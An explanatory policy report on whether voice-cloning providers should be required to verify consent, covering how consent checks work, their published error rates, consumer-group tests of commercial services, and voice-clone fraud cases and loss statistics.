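# Should voice-cloning providers be required to verify the consent of the person cloned?

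## How voice cloning and consent checks work

Voice cloning uses recordings of a person to make synthetic speech that sounds like them. A customer uploads a recording and types a text, and the software reads the text aloud in the copied voice, called a voice clone. Companies that offer cloning as a service, called providers, include ElevenLabs, Speechify, Descript and Resemble AI. The recording doesn't show whether the person on it agreed to be copied. Some providers run a consent check, which is any step the provider itself takes to test whether that person agreed. Others accept self-attestation, in which the customer ticks a box or signs a statement claiming the right to clone the voice, and nobody checks the claim. The policy question is whether the law should require a consent check. US bills and laws on the subject often use the term "digital replica" for a realistic computer-made copy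 of a person's voice or likeness.

### From a short sample to a voice

A cloning model starts out as a general text-to-speech model. Its developers train it on speech from many people, paired with transcripts, until it can predict the sounds a given speaker would make for a given text. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company's cloning model, Voice Engine, takes a 15-second sample of a person's voice, starts from random noise, and removes the noise in stages until the result is close to how that person would say the text. The model itself doesn't change for a new speaker, so copying another voice takes almost no extra work.

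Providers call a quick copy of this kind, made from seconds or minutes of audio, an instant clone. A professional clone involves further training on a longer recording. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for both in a Turkish system that PatientDesk AI sells. Its instant clones use 3 to 30 seconds of audio. Its professional clones involve training a small add-on to the model on one to five minutes of speech, and the whole process takes under five minutes. In a test with four speakers, the extra training raised similarity to the real voice from about 0.65 to 0.77, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. That is a real gain, but the instant clone is already recognisable, which matters because Alania-2 checks consent only for professional clones.

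Listeners can no longer reliably tell the best synthetic speech from real recordings. Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) reports a comparison across 11 languages in which 45.5% of responses favoured the synthetic speech and 44% the real recordings.

Voice cloning has varied lawful uses. *HeyGen Voice* (Andreev, Gusev and colleagues, 2026) lists dubbing, translation, accessibility and video avatars. Audiobooks and company phone lines also use cloned voices. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (OpenAI, 2024) describes partners who tried Voice Engine, including a maker of communication aids for people who cannot speak and a group of doctors whose patient had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. The doctors rebuilt her voice from a video she had recorded for a school project. Her case is difficult for almost every consent check in use.

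### What a developer can choose to do

The strictest choice is to withhold the model. OpenAI did so with Voice Engine in March 2024, giving a preview to a small group of partners and citing the potential for misuse, including in an election year. OpenAI said a broad release should include a check that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to copy. Microsoft also withheld VALL-E 2, a research model that matched human recordings on two benchmarks. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* describes it as purely a research project with no planned product, and lists impersonation and fooling voice-identification systems as risks. The page also says real-world use should include a protocol to ensure that the speaker approves.

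Both companies now sell cloning under other product names and restrict who can use it. According to its developer documentation as of October 2026, OpenAI offers cloning from recordings to "eligible customers", who apply through its sales team and upload a recording of the speaker's consent. Microsoft's MAI-Voice-2, on sale since June 2026, copies a voice from 5 to 60 seconds of audio. According to Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026), customers must apply, wait for approval, then upload a recorded consent statement with the sample. Microsoft claims in its launch announcement that "no unlicensed voice cloning is possible". An application form and an uploaded recording are not enough to support that claim, and Microsoft gives no error rate in either document.

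A looser policy opens the service to everyone but verifies consent for each voice. An even looser policy requires only self-attestation, as Alania-2 does for instant clones. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge that the user's statement is then the only safeguard against misuse.

Developers have the least control when they publish an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without going through a provider. Microsoft has also done this, releasing VibeVoice-TTS, a model for long recordings with several speakers, on 25 August 2025. Eleven days later it took the code down because it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent", according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), which gives no details. The project page still lists a link to the weights. A developer cannot attach a consent check to copies that others already hold. How far that weakens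 a legal duty depends on which tools fraudsters use.

### A consent check, step by step

Two published designs show how consent checks work. One is Alania-2's check on professional clones. The other is the "voice consent gate." *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, provided a demonstration and code for it.

Some consent checks generate a new script for each request, which rules out old recordings such as a podcast or a voicemail greeting. Alania-2 draws a sentence from about three million combinations, and the sentence expires after 15 minutes. In the Hugging Face demo, a language model writes about twenty words that state consent and name the cloning model, and adds a remark on an everyday topic. OpenAI uses a fixed sentence instead. Its customers upload a recording of the sentence in one of 16 languages and can use the same recording for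 several voices. Anyone who obtains that recording therefore has the recording the check requires.

Alania-2's script has a different weakness. Reading its random sentence shows that the speaker was present, but doesn't show that they knew why they were reading it. In principle, a fraudster could talk someone into reading it. Hugging Face's wording mostly fixes this because the speaker has to say that they consent to cloning.

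Both designs require a live reading into a microphone. Hugging Face recommends blocking uploads so that nobody can submit an edited recording. An attacker can still play audio into the microphone through a loudspeaker, so requiring a live reading mostly takes away their time to prepare.

The **word-matching check** uses speech-recognition software to transcribe the consent reading and compare it with the script. A match shows that a person or a machine produced the sentence, but not whose voice it was. The Hugging Face demo runs no further check, but it clones the voice from the consent reading itself, so the consenting voice and the cloned voice are necessarily the same. A person could still generate the sentence with another cloning system, a loophole Hugging Face concedes when it calls the design "not foolproof". Hugging Face also suggests a variant that clones from older files the speaker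 has approved. Without a further test, this variant leaves a much bigger loophole, since anyone could read the sentence and then upload somebody else's recordings.

**Speaker matching.** A further test uses software to score how likely two recordings are to come from the same person. *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) describes how the software turns each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as a voiceprint, and compares the two. In a consent check, the two recordings are the upload and the live reading. The provider picks a threshold, and a score above it counts as a match. Raising the threshold stops more impostors but also turns away more honest people.

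Alania-2 is unusual in having published error rates. Saygili and colleagues report that, at a threshold of 0.45, the check rejects 0.5% of genuine readings and accepts 0.45% of impostor pairs. The sample was 13 speakers, which gave 84 same-speaker pairs and 2,460 different-speaker pairs. The 0.45% acceptance rate corresponds to 11 pairs. The 0.5% rejection rate must be an estimate or come from some other count, because one failure in 84 pairs would be 1.2%. Even with no failures in 84 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.5%.

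The larger problem is that the impostors were other real people speaking in their own voices, whereas an attacker would use a clone. Alania-2's own instant clones score about 0.65 against the person they copy, well above 0.45 if the check uses the same similarity scale, as seems likely. PatientDesk AI anticipated this, and its service blocks synthesis of any sentence that is pending as a challenge. But other companies and the developers of open-weight models have no reason to block those sentences.

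Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, trained three open cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. They submitted the clones to a speaker-matching model set to accept only one human impostor in 10,000. It accepted 43.1% of the clones from one system, 56.2% from another and 82.7% from the third. Speaker matching is a good check against a customer who uploads a stranger's voice and reads the consent script in their own, but a weak one against a customer who already has a clone of that voice.

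A **liveness test** checks whether a person is speaking now, rather than a device playing back or synthesising a voice. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) treats replayed recordings and synthetic speech as the two threats. A fresh script already prevents simple replay, so the liveness test in a consent check has to catch synthetic speech. The Alania-2 report describes no such test.

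Detection of synthetic speech improved a good deal during 2026. In January, Hong and colleagues reported a detector with an equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections are equally common) of 0.83%. On speech from eight generators absent from its training data, the rate rose to 24.84%. By late October, the best commercial detectors did far better. In *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) describe a test on 4,524 English clips, half real and half from about 25 synthesis systems. The two leading detectors made three errors each. Selvarajan and colleagues work for the company that makes both detectors, but the benchmark's operator, Podonos, kept the answers private and did the scoring.

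The other detectors in the ranking did worse. One commercial detector missed 30.5% of the synthetic clips, and another flagged as fake 53.7% of the real speech it accepted as input. Nine of the 11 detectors with downloadable weights scored close to chance. A provider's advertised liveness test could therefore be excellent or useless. The benchmark also used digital files, and detectors often do worse when an attacker plays the synthetic speech through a loudspeaker. *ReplayFactor* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 11.86% for a baseline detector on one public test set, and 3.05% for a detector designed to handle replayed speech.

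The provider keeps a record of the consent check in case the person later objects. Hugging Face suggests saving the consent audio when the speaker is agreeing to future uses. Microsoft requires a statement in which the speaker gives their own name and the name of the company that will use the voice, which makes the recording more useful in a dispute. PatientDesk AI keeps the customer's statement of consent but never stores the voiceprints, and it deletes uploads seven days after training. This is better for privacy but leaves less evidence to examine later. No record settles how long consent lasts or what it covers, and the speaker may change their mind. HeyGen lets the person cloned ask for removal at any time.

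### What the error rates mean in practice

Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that a provider receives 10,000 cloning requests and 100 of them lack consent. The table shows the result under an illustrative pair of error rates and under published ones.

| Error rates | Honest customers turned away, of 9,900 | Unauthorised clones let through, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative: 2% wrongly rejected, 5% wrongly accepted | 198 | 5 |
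| Saygili and colleagues: 0.5% and 0.45%, impostors using their own voices | about 50 | fewer than 1 |
| The same 0.5%, with every impostor using a clone that passes as often as in Hong and colleagues | about 50 | 43 to 83 |

The last row gives only a rough sense of scale, because it combines results from two different systems and applies only if no liveness test stops the attack. Still, the attacker's method matters far more than the choice between 0.45% and 5%.

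At the illustrative rates, the provider refuses 293 requests, about two in three of them from honest customers. Any fairly accurate check will refuse many honest customers for each attacker it stops if abuse is rare enough. For most of the 198 honest customers refused here, the inconvenience is small, since they can read another sentence in a quieter room. Retries also help attackers. If an attacker has a 5% chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once in three tries is about 14%. A provider that limits retries to prevent this burdens people who fail for a lasting reason.

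### Who bears the cost

An actor who uploads a character performance and reads the consent script in an everyday voice may well fail the check, but can easily fix this by reading the script in character. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor* (Kato, 2026) cites an experiment with ten female voice actors in which the equal error rate of speaker matching was 2.60% when both recordings used the same character style and 25.10% when the styles differed.

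People with impaired speech have no such remedy. *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026) examined clones of speakers with dysarthria, a condition in which weak or poorly controlled muscles distort speech. In a speaker-matching model, several speakers' clones formed tight groups, but one speaker's spread out towards other people's voices, which makes confusion with them more likely. The result is only suggestive because these were clones rather than live readings. Someone who has lost their speech altogether cannot read a script at all. The patient with the school video could not have read one fluently, and even if she had, her voice might not have matched the recording.

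People who have died or cannot speak cannot read a consent script aloud. Their families or carers would need a different process, in which an executor or guardian gives permission and the provider checks documents. This is slower and takes more staff time, and a letter may be easier to forge than a live reading.

Archive recordings raise a further difficulty, because a customer may have a valid licence to the recording but no consent from the speaker. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), a research project that cloned voices from existing speech collections, states that dataset and copyright licences "do not themselves constitute consent for voice cloning". The researchers had no specific consent from the speakers, so they restricted the synthetic audio to approved, non-commercial research. A documentary maker in the same position would have to trace each speaker and get consent, or drop the voice.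 If the speaker is alive and willing, Hugging Face's variant for existing recordings would be enough.

### Safeguards that answer other questions

Providers often mention consent checks alongside measures that serve other purposes. Verifying a customer's identity, by passport or payment card, lets the provider identify the customer to the police if asked. It does not show whose voice the customer uploaded, so someone with valid documents could still clone a neighbour's voice. Alania-2's check links a reading to a recording but does not establish anyone's name, and a name spoken in a consent statement is weak evidence of identity unless somebody compares it with a document.

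A watermark is a signal hidden in the generated audio that software can detect later. Both Voice Engine and HeyGen Voice use one. It helps to trace a clip to the service that made it, but by then the harm may have happened. Authorised and unauthorised clones both carry the watermark, so its presence doesn't show whether the person cloned gave consent.

A blocked-voice list is a set of voices, usually of public figures, that the provider's system refuses to clone. It needs no cooperation from the people on it, but it doesn't protect anyone else. It also relies on matching a speaker against many voices. Kato tested such matching on clones, using a roster of 1,168 Japanese voice actors. With a general English model, roughly half the clones of people outside the roster were wrongly matched to someone on it, while 32% of one system's clones of people on the roster went undetected. A model trained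 on voice actors cut the wrongful matches to between 1.5% and 10%. Matching should work better for a short list of politicians, because trained actors sound unusually alike and a provider would be screening uploads rather than finished clones. If the list were long enough to cover everyone with a voice worth stealing, the system would start to refuse people because they sound like someone on it.

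## Tests of commercial voice-cloning services

Few providers publish error rates for their consent checks. Most of the public evidence comes from outsiders who sign up as ordinary customers and try to clone somebody's voice without permission. One news outlet and three campaigning nonprofits published such tests between May 2024 and July 2026. These tests can show what a service required of a customer on a particular day, but not how many real customers clone people's voices without permission.

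### The Consumer Reports study

The best-known test is Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, from March 2025. Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that rates consumer products, used public audio of one of its employees to try to clone the voice on six services. Justin Brookman, the organisation's director of technology policy, told a US Senate subcommittee that the researchers had picked companies with free or cheap tools and a range of safeguards (*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, 2025). Because they chose the companies for contrast, their results are a poor guide to what share of the whole market checks for consent.

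ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo relied on self-attestation, and each produced a clone after the researchers ticked a box or made a similar statement. Testing one employee's voice is enough to show this, because a tick box works the same way whoever's voice is recorded.

Descript and Resemble AI had stricter requirements. Descript required a recorded consent statement, but accounts differ on Resemble AI. Brookman told the senators that both companies made customers speak a specific phrase. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) and an NBC News story carried by NBC Miami say instead that Resemble AI required customers to record audio live, which according to IT Brew applied to the first clone. The news accounts are probably more accurate, since they describe the two companies separately, while Brookman covers both in one sentence.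 Both versions could also be true if the live recording had to contain a set phrase.

The researchers got past Resemble AI's requirement, although IT Brew reports that the resulting clone was not "compelling". They judged that a customer could get past Descript's requirement too. That explains why NBC counted five services with easily bypassed safeguards, while Consumer Reports' own headline figure was four services without basic safeguards. Results from a single voice are weak evidence, because a method that produces a poor clone of one person might produce a good clone of another.

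The researchers also noted that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked customers only for a name, an email address or both. ElevenLabs charged $5 for a custom voice and Resemble AI charged $1, according to NBC Miami, so both presumably had payment details. Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT thus had neither a consent check nor much information about who their customers were. Self-attestation is weakest in such cases, because if a customer lies on the form and so breaks the terms of service, the company can do little except close an account that the customer can easily replace.

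Consumer Reports recommended that companies confirm the speaker's consent, for example by having customers upload audio of a unique script. It also wanted them to:

- collect credit card details;
- watermark their output, and offer a tool that recognises it;
- refuse to clone celebrities and politicians;
- block phrases common in scams;
- consider supervising the cloning themselves instead of selling a do-it-yourself product.

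The unique script is the item aimed most directly at consent, but the example is loosely worded. A company could follow the example without comparing the script reading with the voice it clones. Accepting uploads would also let in the edited recordings that Hugging Face's live-microphone rule is meant to keep out.

Consumer Reports then delivered a petition with more than 75,000 signatures to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, urging it to investigate companies whose products enable voice-cloning scams and to resume work on a rule about impersonating individuals. In October 2025 it cited the study again in *Assembly Bill 853* (2025), a letter asking California's governor to sign a bill on labelling AI-made content. The letter describes the bill as a way to help people recognise fakes once they exist. The bill would not require anyone to check consent, so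 it would not close the gap the study found.

The companies defended their safeguards. Resemble AI told NBC News that it had "robust safeguards" against impersonation. According to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*, ElevenLabs listed customer screening, a spoken verification test, a blocked-voice list covering hundreds of public figures, and signed metadata that marks audio as its own. These accounts may be accurate, but the researchers were still able to clone a colleague's voice by ticking a box.

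### Two tests from 2024

Two older tests covered many of the same services, and one of them reported figures. In May 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, tested the six most visited public voice-cloning tools. Its researchers tried to make each tool produce five false statements in the voice of each of eight politicians from the US, the UK and the EU, for a total of 40 recordings per tool. They judged 193 of the 240 recordings (80%) to be convincing fakes.

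| Service | Required statement or blocked voices | Convincing | Blocked | Unconvincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speechify | Neither | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| PlayHT | Neither | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Invideo AI | Required statement | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| Descript | Required statement | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Veed | Required statement | 27 | 0 | 13 |
| ElevenLabs | Blocked voices | 14 | 25 | 1 |

The total of 240 makes the test look larger than it was. It is better described as 48 attempts to clone a voice, eight on each service, because a service that accepts a politician's voice will usually read out all five statements, and one that refuses the voice will read none. ElevenLabs' 25 blocked recordings, for example, were all five statements for each of five politicians (Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer). It let the researchers clone all three EU politicians.

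The 80% figure is also a limited measure of consent checks because it reflects what a prepared attacker can do. Invideo AI, Descript and Veed required customers to supply a recording of a specific statement, so public audio of the politician was not enough, but the researchers got past this requirement at all three. Invideo AI also refused at first to produce a false bomb threat in two of the voices, and the researchers got past that too. The final count lists none of the 120 recordings as blocked, and the 21 failures were clips that didn't sound right. Someone who had only a video of the prime minister and didn't try to get around the requirement would have failed at those three services and succeeded at Speechify and PlayHT.

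Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent* followed in June 2024. Its reporters tried to clone an identifiable person's voice on eight services. Most had no practical barrier. Lovo had an optional form for the voice owner's contact details. Descript and Veed checked whether the spoken words matched a provided script, but the reporters got past the check.

The exception was Respeecher, which sells to film and games companies. Customers fill in a request describing the purpose and the person, and the company requires a signed agreement before it makes a clone. This is close to the supervised cloning that Consumer Reports later suggested. Respeecher warns that the work "may be costly", and this kind of service would be hard to offer at $5 a month. The reporters seem to have relied on Respeecher's stated procedure without testing it, so this is weaker evidence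 than a failed attempt to fool the company would be.

Proof News disclosed that its sample was small and that it started from the hypothesis that companies don't protect people adequately. The campaign groups also had causes of their own. These prior views could have influenced which services were tested and whether a clip was judged "convincing". They are much less likely to have affected reports of whether a service showed a tick box, which any customer could confirm. The two tests from 2024 and the Consumer Reports study also overlap heavily. Together they include 20 service tests but cover only ten services, and ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Descript appear in all three.

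Veed's co-founder, Sabba Keynejad, told Proof News that the way its reporters got past his company's check was "an unrealistic use case". He said that somebody intent on harm would have no reason to go to that trouble at Veed, and that other companies should tighten their security. He is probably right about the attacker. In 2024 a fraudster could choose among several services, some of them free, that only asked users to tick a box, so Veed's check inconvenienced its customers and did little to protect anyone else. But this is a good argument for a rule that binds every provider. The Center for Countering Digital Hate made a similar argument for binding industry-wide standards, saying that companies would otherwise compete by taking greater risks. Neither argument covers open-weight models.

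### ElevenLabs' two sets of rules

ElevenLabs' safeguard depends on the product. In June 2024, its professional version cost $99 a month and required customers to complete what the company calls a "voice CAPTCHA". The $5 version required only self-attestation, and Consumer Reports found the same requirement when it made a clone nine months later. None of the published tests covered the professional version, so they don't show how well the voice CAPTCHA works.

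PatientDesk AI makes the same distinction with Alania-2. This is commercially sensible, because few people will put up with a verification step for a $5 product. But it puts the check on the wrong product for protecting the person cloned, because a fraudster who needs only one plausible phone call can use the cheap version.

ElevenLabs' blocked-voice list has grown. In June 2024 it covered candidates in US presidential elections and UK elections for prime minister, which fits the pattern the Center for Countering Digital Hate had found a month earlier. By March 2025 the company described a list of hundreds of public figures, and by April 2026 it said it blocked celebrities as well. Veed told Proof News that it had recently started to block well-known politicians and celebrities, so the Center's figures for both companies may have gone out of date within weeks. Longer lists would not have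 changed the Consumer Reports result, because the voice in that test belonged to an ordinary employee.

ElevenLabs described its safeguards to Proof News in 2024, Consumer Reports in 2025 and the news site Axios in 2026. As reported, it did not say in any of those statements whether the law should require a consent check. Keynejad came closer to taking a position when he called for industry-wide collaboration and hoped other companies would add security measures, but he was asking for voluntary action.

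### Speechify's script

The most recent test covered only Speechify. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), prepared by law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, accuses the company of unfair and deceptive practices. The advocacy group addressed the complaint to the FTC and state attorneys general in July. The testers opened free and paid accounts and cloned the voices of two people, a private individual and Joe Biden.

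Speechify asked the customer to read a script aloud, but the testers found that the software accepted speech that didn't match it. It then asked the customer to enter a name and tick a box affirming, among other things, that the voice didn't belong to a celebrity or political figure. It verified neither the name nor the affirmation. The testers were still able to clone Biden's voice and generate the message from the 2024 New Hampshire robocall. They also entered several messages modelled on known scams, and the service voiced all of them.

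The Federation is arguing a case, and its complaint doesn't state how many attempts the testers made. Still, its central claim is specific and easy to test, and a few attempts are enough to show that software isn't comparing a reading with a script. The Federation adds that Speechify never answered the questions Consumer Reports sent it for the 2025 study. It also quotes Speechify's marketing promise that customers could "clone anyone's voice in seconds".

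Speechify's reason for including the script is less certain. The Federation treats it as a sham safeguard because it appears beside the consent box. A script can also help get a clean sample of the right length. If that was its purpose, Speechify had no consent check, only a screen that resembled one. Consumer Reports had recorded only self-attestation in March 2025, so Speechify may have added the script afterwards, or the earlier testers may have taken a route through the service that didn't show it.

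This is a serious problem for anyone drafting a law. If a statute required providers to have the speaker read a consent statement before making a clone, Speechify could arguably comply by adding a mention of consent to its script, without using software to check the words or the voice. A requirement to have "a technical mechanism" would be even vaguer.

A tighter rule would list the attempts that a check must refuse, such as a reading that departs from the script, a reading by someone other than the person cloned, and a reading in a synthetic voice. A regulator could then open an account and try them, roughly as the Federation did. This costs little and doesn't rely on the company's description of its own system. Synthetic voices are the hardest to test for because detectors vary so much in quality, and a pass mark set this year might be of little use next year. The rule would also need to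 limit how many honest customers a provider may turn away, or a company could pass by refusing nearly everyone.

### Senator Hassan's questions

The companies hold figures that no outside tester can collect. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, asked for some of them in letters to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and Veed. The letters cite Proof News and Consumer Reports (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Hassan asked ElevenLabs and Lovo how they verify that a speaker has consented, whether they require live audio and, if not, why, and how they make sure that audio submitted for verification is authentic.

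She also asked how many users and attempts each company had caught breaking its rules on cloning without consent, and how many of those it caught before the clone was made. That breakdown would be more useful than the total, because a company that finds most violations afterwards, through complaints or reviews of finished audio, has a check that isn't working when it could prevent harm. For public figures, she asked what percentage of unauthorised attempts the company stops in real time.

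Even full answers would count only the abuse that a company noticed, so a careless provider could truthfully report few cases and might look better than a strict one that searched harder. A stated success rate has a similar flaw, because the company has to estimate how many attempts it missed. An auditor could get better evidence by taking a random sample of clones and contacting the people whose voices were copied, although a provider that never asked whose voice it was cloning would struggle to find them.

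Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* noted that nobody had accused the four companies of wrongdoing. ElevenLabs told Axios that it had "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including blocked voices and automated and human review. The statement as reported contained no figures. Lovo, Speechify and Veed did not immediately respond to Axios' request for comment.

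## Fraud cases, testimony and loss figures

A consent check can stop a fraud only if the fraudster cloned a real person's voice through a provider and had no easy substitute. Most victims can't even establish that the voice was a clone, so the case record is hard to use, but it does show which kinds of fraud a check could plausibly stop.

### Calls from a relative in trouble

Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, described one of the earliest cases in *Testimony before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (2023). In February 2020, he received a call from what sounded like his son, crying and under arrest after a car crash. A supposed public defender then asked for $9,000, payable at what turned out to be bitcoin kiosks. Schildhorn had set off for the bank before his son reached him by video call. He told the senators that the voice had his son's exact cadence and that AI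 was "the only conclusion I can come up with". The Philadelphia police wouldn't get involved because he had lost no money, so his conclusion remains untested.

Matthew Ferraro, a lawyer and former Homeland Security official who has worked on deepfakes since 2019, calls this the earliest such case he knows of (*Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro*, 2026). The early date is some reason to doubt that the voice was cloned, since a convincing clone took more skill to make in 2020 and ElevenLabs did not exist until 2022. An accomplice sobbing on the phone might also have passed for the son.

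Jennifer DeStefano, from Scottsdale, Arizona, testified in June 2023 about a call that Gizmodo dates to 20 January that year. The callers demanded $1 million for her 15-year-old daughter, according to The Daily Wire's *Mom Tells Senate Terrifying Story Of Ransom Plot Using AI*. Courthouse News reports that they also told her to get into a van with $50,000 in cash. Her husband then confirmed that the girl was safe with him. The witness list in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023) describes DeStefano as the victim of an AI deepfake, but nobody has publicly identified the tool. The daughter had no public social media accounts, but interviews she had given about school and sports could have supplied the few seconds of audio that a clone needs. If the callers used a service that only asked users to attest that they had consent, requiring the person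 cloned to read a statement live would have stopped them from cloning her voice there, because they had only recordings of her.

In February 2024 Consumer Reports asked people across the US whether a scammer had phoned them in a familiar or famous voice. Brookman gave the Senate seven of the replies in May 2025. One New Yorker went to the bank for $5,000 and refused to believe the teller who told her it was a scam, because she was sure she had heard her grandson. Another thought the voice was exactly right but recognized the scam because the caller said "Gramma" and her grandson calls her "Gramma Beth". None of the seven named a voice-cloning tool, and because Consumer Reports had asked for this kind of story, the replies can't show how common such calls are.

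In several of these calls, the relative speaks only briefly before a "lawyer" or an "officer" takes over, so an instant clone would be good enough.

Even a criminal conviction may not show what tool the scammer used. Senator Hassan's letters to the cloning companies cite a New York man who went to prison in June 2025 for his part in taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. As the Joint Economic Committee presents the case, the evidence that he used AI is what the victims said they heard. A letter to two federal agencies from Senators Amy Klobuchar and Susan Collins, published by the Office of Senator Klobuchar (2023), also describes three family-emergency calls as clones without explaining how anyone knew.

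The most recent witness, Deborah Del Mastro, told the Senate Aging Committee in July 2026 that a man had claimed to be holding her daughter and "put on her voice". WZMQ 19 reports that she spent five hours on the phone and sent more than $5,000.

### How well listeners detect clones

Hassan's letters also cite *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, 2025), which reports two kinds of listening test. In one, participants judged whether two recordings were of the same person. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they answered "same person" about 80% of the time. In the other, participants judged whether a single recording was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified AI voices about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

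The participants were judging strangers, and a parent knows a child's voice far better. But the participants were calm and knew that some of the voices were fake. The study makes the victims' accounts more believable in one respect, since a clone could well have fooled them, but it also makes their belief that they heard a clone less reliable. Someone who can barely tell a clone from a real recording can't be sure afterwards that the caller was a clone rather than a person imitating the voice.

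Mistaken reports of cloning are a serious problem for surveys. Ferraro cites a survey by Hiya, a company that sells call screening, in which 26% of UK respondents said they had received a call from a deepfake voice within a year. Of those, 35% said they had lost money. Taken at face value, these figures mean that about one UK resident in eleven lost money to a deepfake voice in a single year. They shouldn't be treated as a measurement of cloning, because many respondents probably blamed AI for ordinary scam calls.

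### What the loss figures count

The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with reported losses of $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. The category includes fake social profiles, identity documents and videos as well as voice clones, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

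| Reported losses, 2025 | What the figure counts | Connection with cloned voices |
|---|---|---|
| $893 million (FBI) | All complaints that mention AI | Voices are one of several techniques |
| $632 million (FBI) | AI-related investment scams | Some used cloned celebrity voices |
| $19 million (FBI) | AI-related romance scams | Often fake profiles and written chat |
| Over $5 million (FBI) | "Distress" calls from supposed relatives | The closest match |
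| $3.5 billion (FTC) | All imposter scams | Includes texts and emails, with or without AI |

iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* shows that investment scams make up about 71% of the FBI's total. The figure for distress calls comes from SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*, which does not specify whether it covers all such calls or only those that involved AI. Either way, distress-call scams dominate the testimony but account for well under 1% of the total that senators quote alongside them.

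The true losses are certainly higher. The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low, and many victims never report. Winters (2026), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record of Ben Winters*, gives an estimate from the Consumer Federation of America, where he works, that the real cost of all scams is 7 to 25 times the reported amount. Even at 25 times, the $5 million in reported losses from distress scams would come to about $125 million. But money is a poor measure of the harm from these calls, since Schildhorn and DeStefano paid nothing and their cases would not add to any of these totals.

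A consent check would apply to some celebrity investment scams. Winters describes a 2023 campaign that dubbed a clone of Elon Musk's voice over old footage to promote a fake trading platform, and a Texan pensioner lost $10,000 to it. Brookman mentions a report of a $690,000 loss after a deepfaked Musk endorsement. Requiring a live reading would make such a voice harder to produce, though a blocked-voice list is the more direct remedy for someone that famous.

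The FTC's $3.5 billion is an even poorer measure of losses to voice cloning, because it covers imposters who reached people by text, phone, email, social media and search results (FTC, 2026). Losses to people posing as businesses came to nearly $1 billion and losses to people posing as government to about $920 million, together more than half the total. A caller who claims to be from a bank's fraud department can use their own voice or a stock synthetic one, because the customer doesn't know what the department's employees sound like. Winters calls voice-cloning tools central to government impersonation and asks Congress to require consent safeguards for cloned voices, but this overstates what a consent check could do about most such calls.

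Press reports sometimes fail to make these distinctions. WSHU's *Seniors lost $8 billion to AI scams last year* (2026) attributes to AI roughly the amount that Americans over 60 reported losing to all internet crime, about $7.7 billion. Their AI-related losses were $352 million, according to AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans.

### What banks and investigators asked for

Banks see the payments, so they have a useful view of where fraud could be stopped. Paul Benda testified for the American Bankers Association at the July hearing (*Testimony of Paul Benda*, 2026). He said that voice cloning can remove one of the main reasons a victim would question a family-emergency call, but his recommendations to Congress cover phone companies, social media advertising, identity systems and information sharing, not cloning services. This omission is more telling because banks have an interest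 in placing responsibility on other industries, though it may only reflect how much of their fraud begins with a fake caller ID. Benda cites a survey of 14 large banks that found an average of 26,196 bank-impersonation scams per bank in 2025.

The Joint Economic Committee's March 2026 hearing focused on overseas scam compounds and coordination between federal agencies, according to the committee's *ICYMI*. The committee's *The Rising Global Scam Economy* (2026) lists witnesses from the Justice Department, the FBI, the FTC and several other bodies, but none from a bank or cloning company. The organised groups that run such compounds are the offenders most able to switch to another tool if a cloning service refuses them.

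### The Biden robocall

The clearest case of a voice clone traced to a provider is a political robocall. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, paid Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, $150 to make the recording. Carpenter used ElevenLabs and told NBC News that the job took less than 20 minutes and cost him $1. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about the dangers of AI.

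Pindrop, a company that detects synthetic speech, compared the recording with the output of more than 100 speech generators and concluded within days that it almost certainly came from ElevenLabs or a system with similar components. Carpenter's own account in February also pointed to ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that by May the company was refusing to clone Biden's voice.

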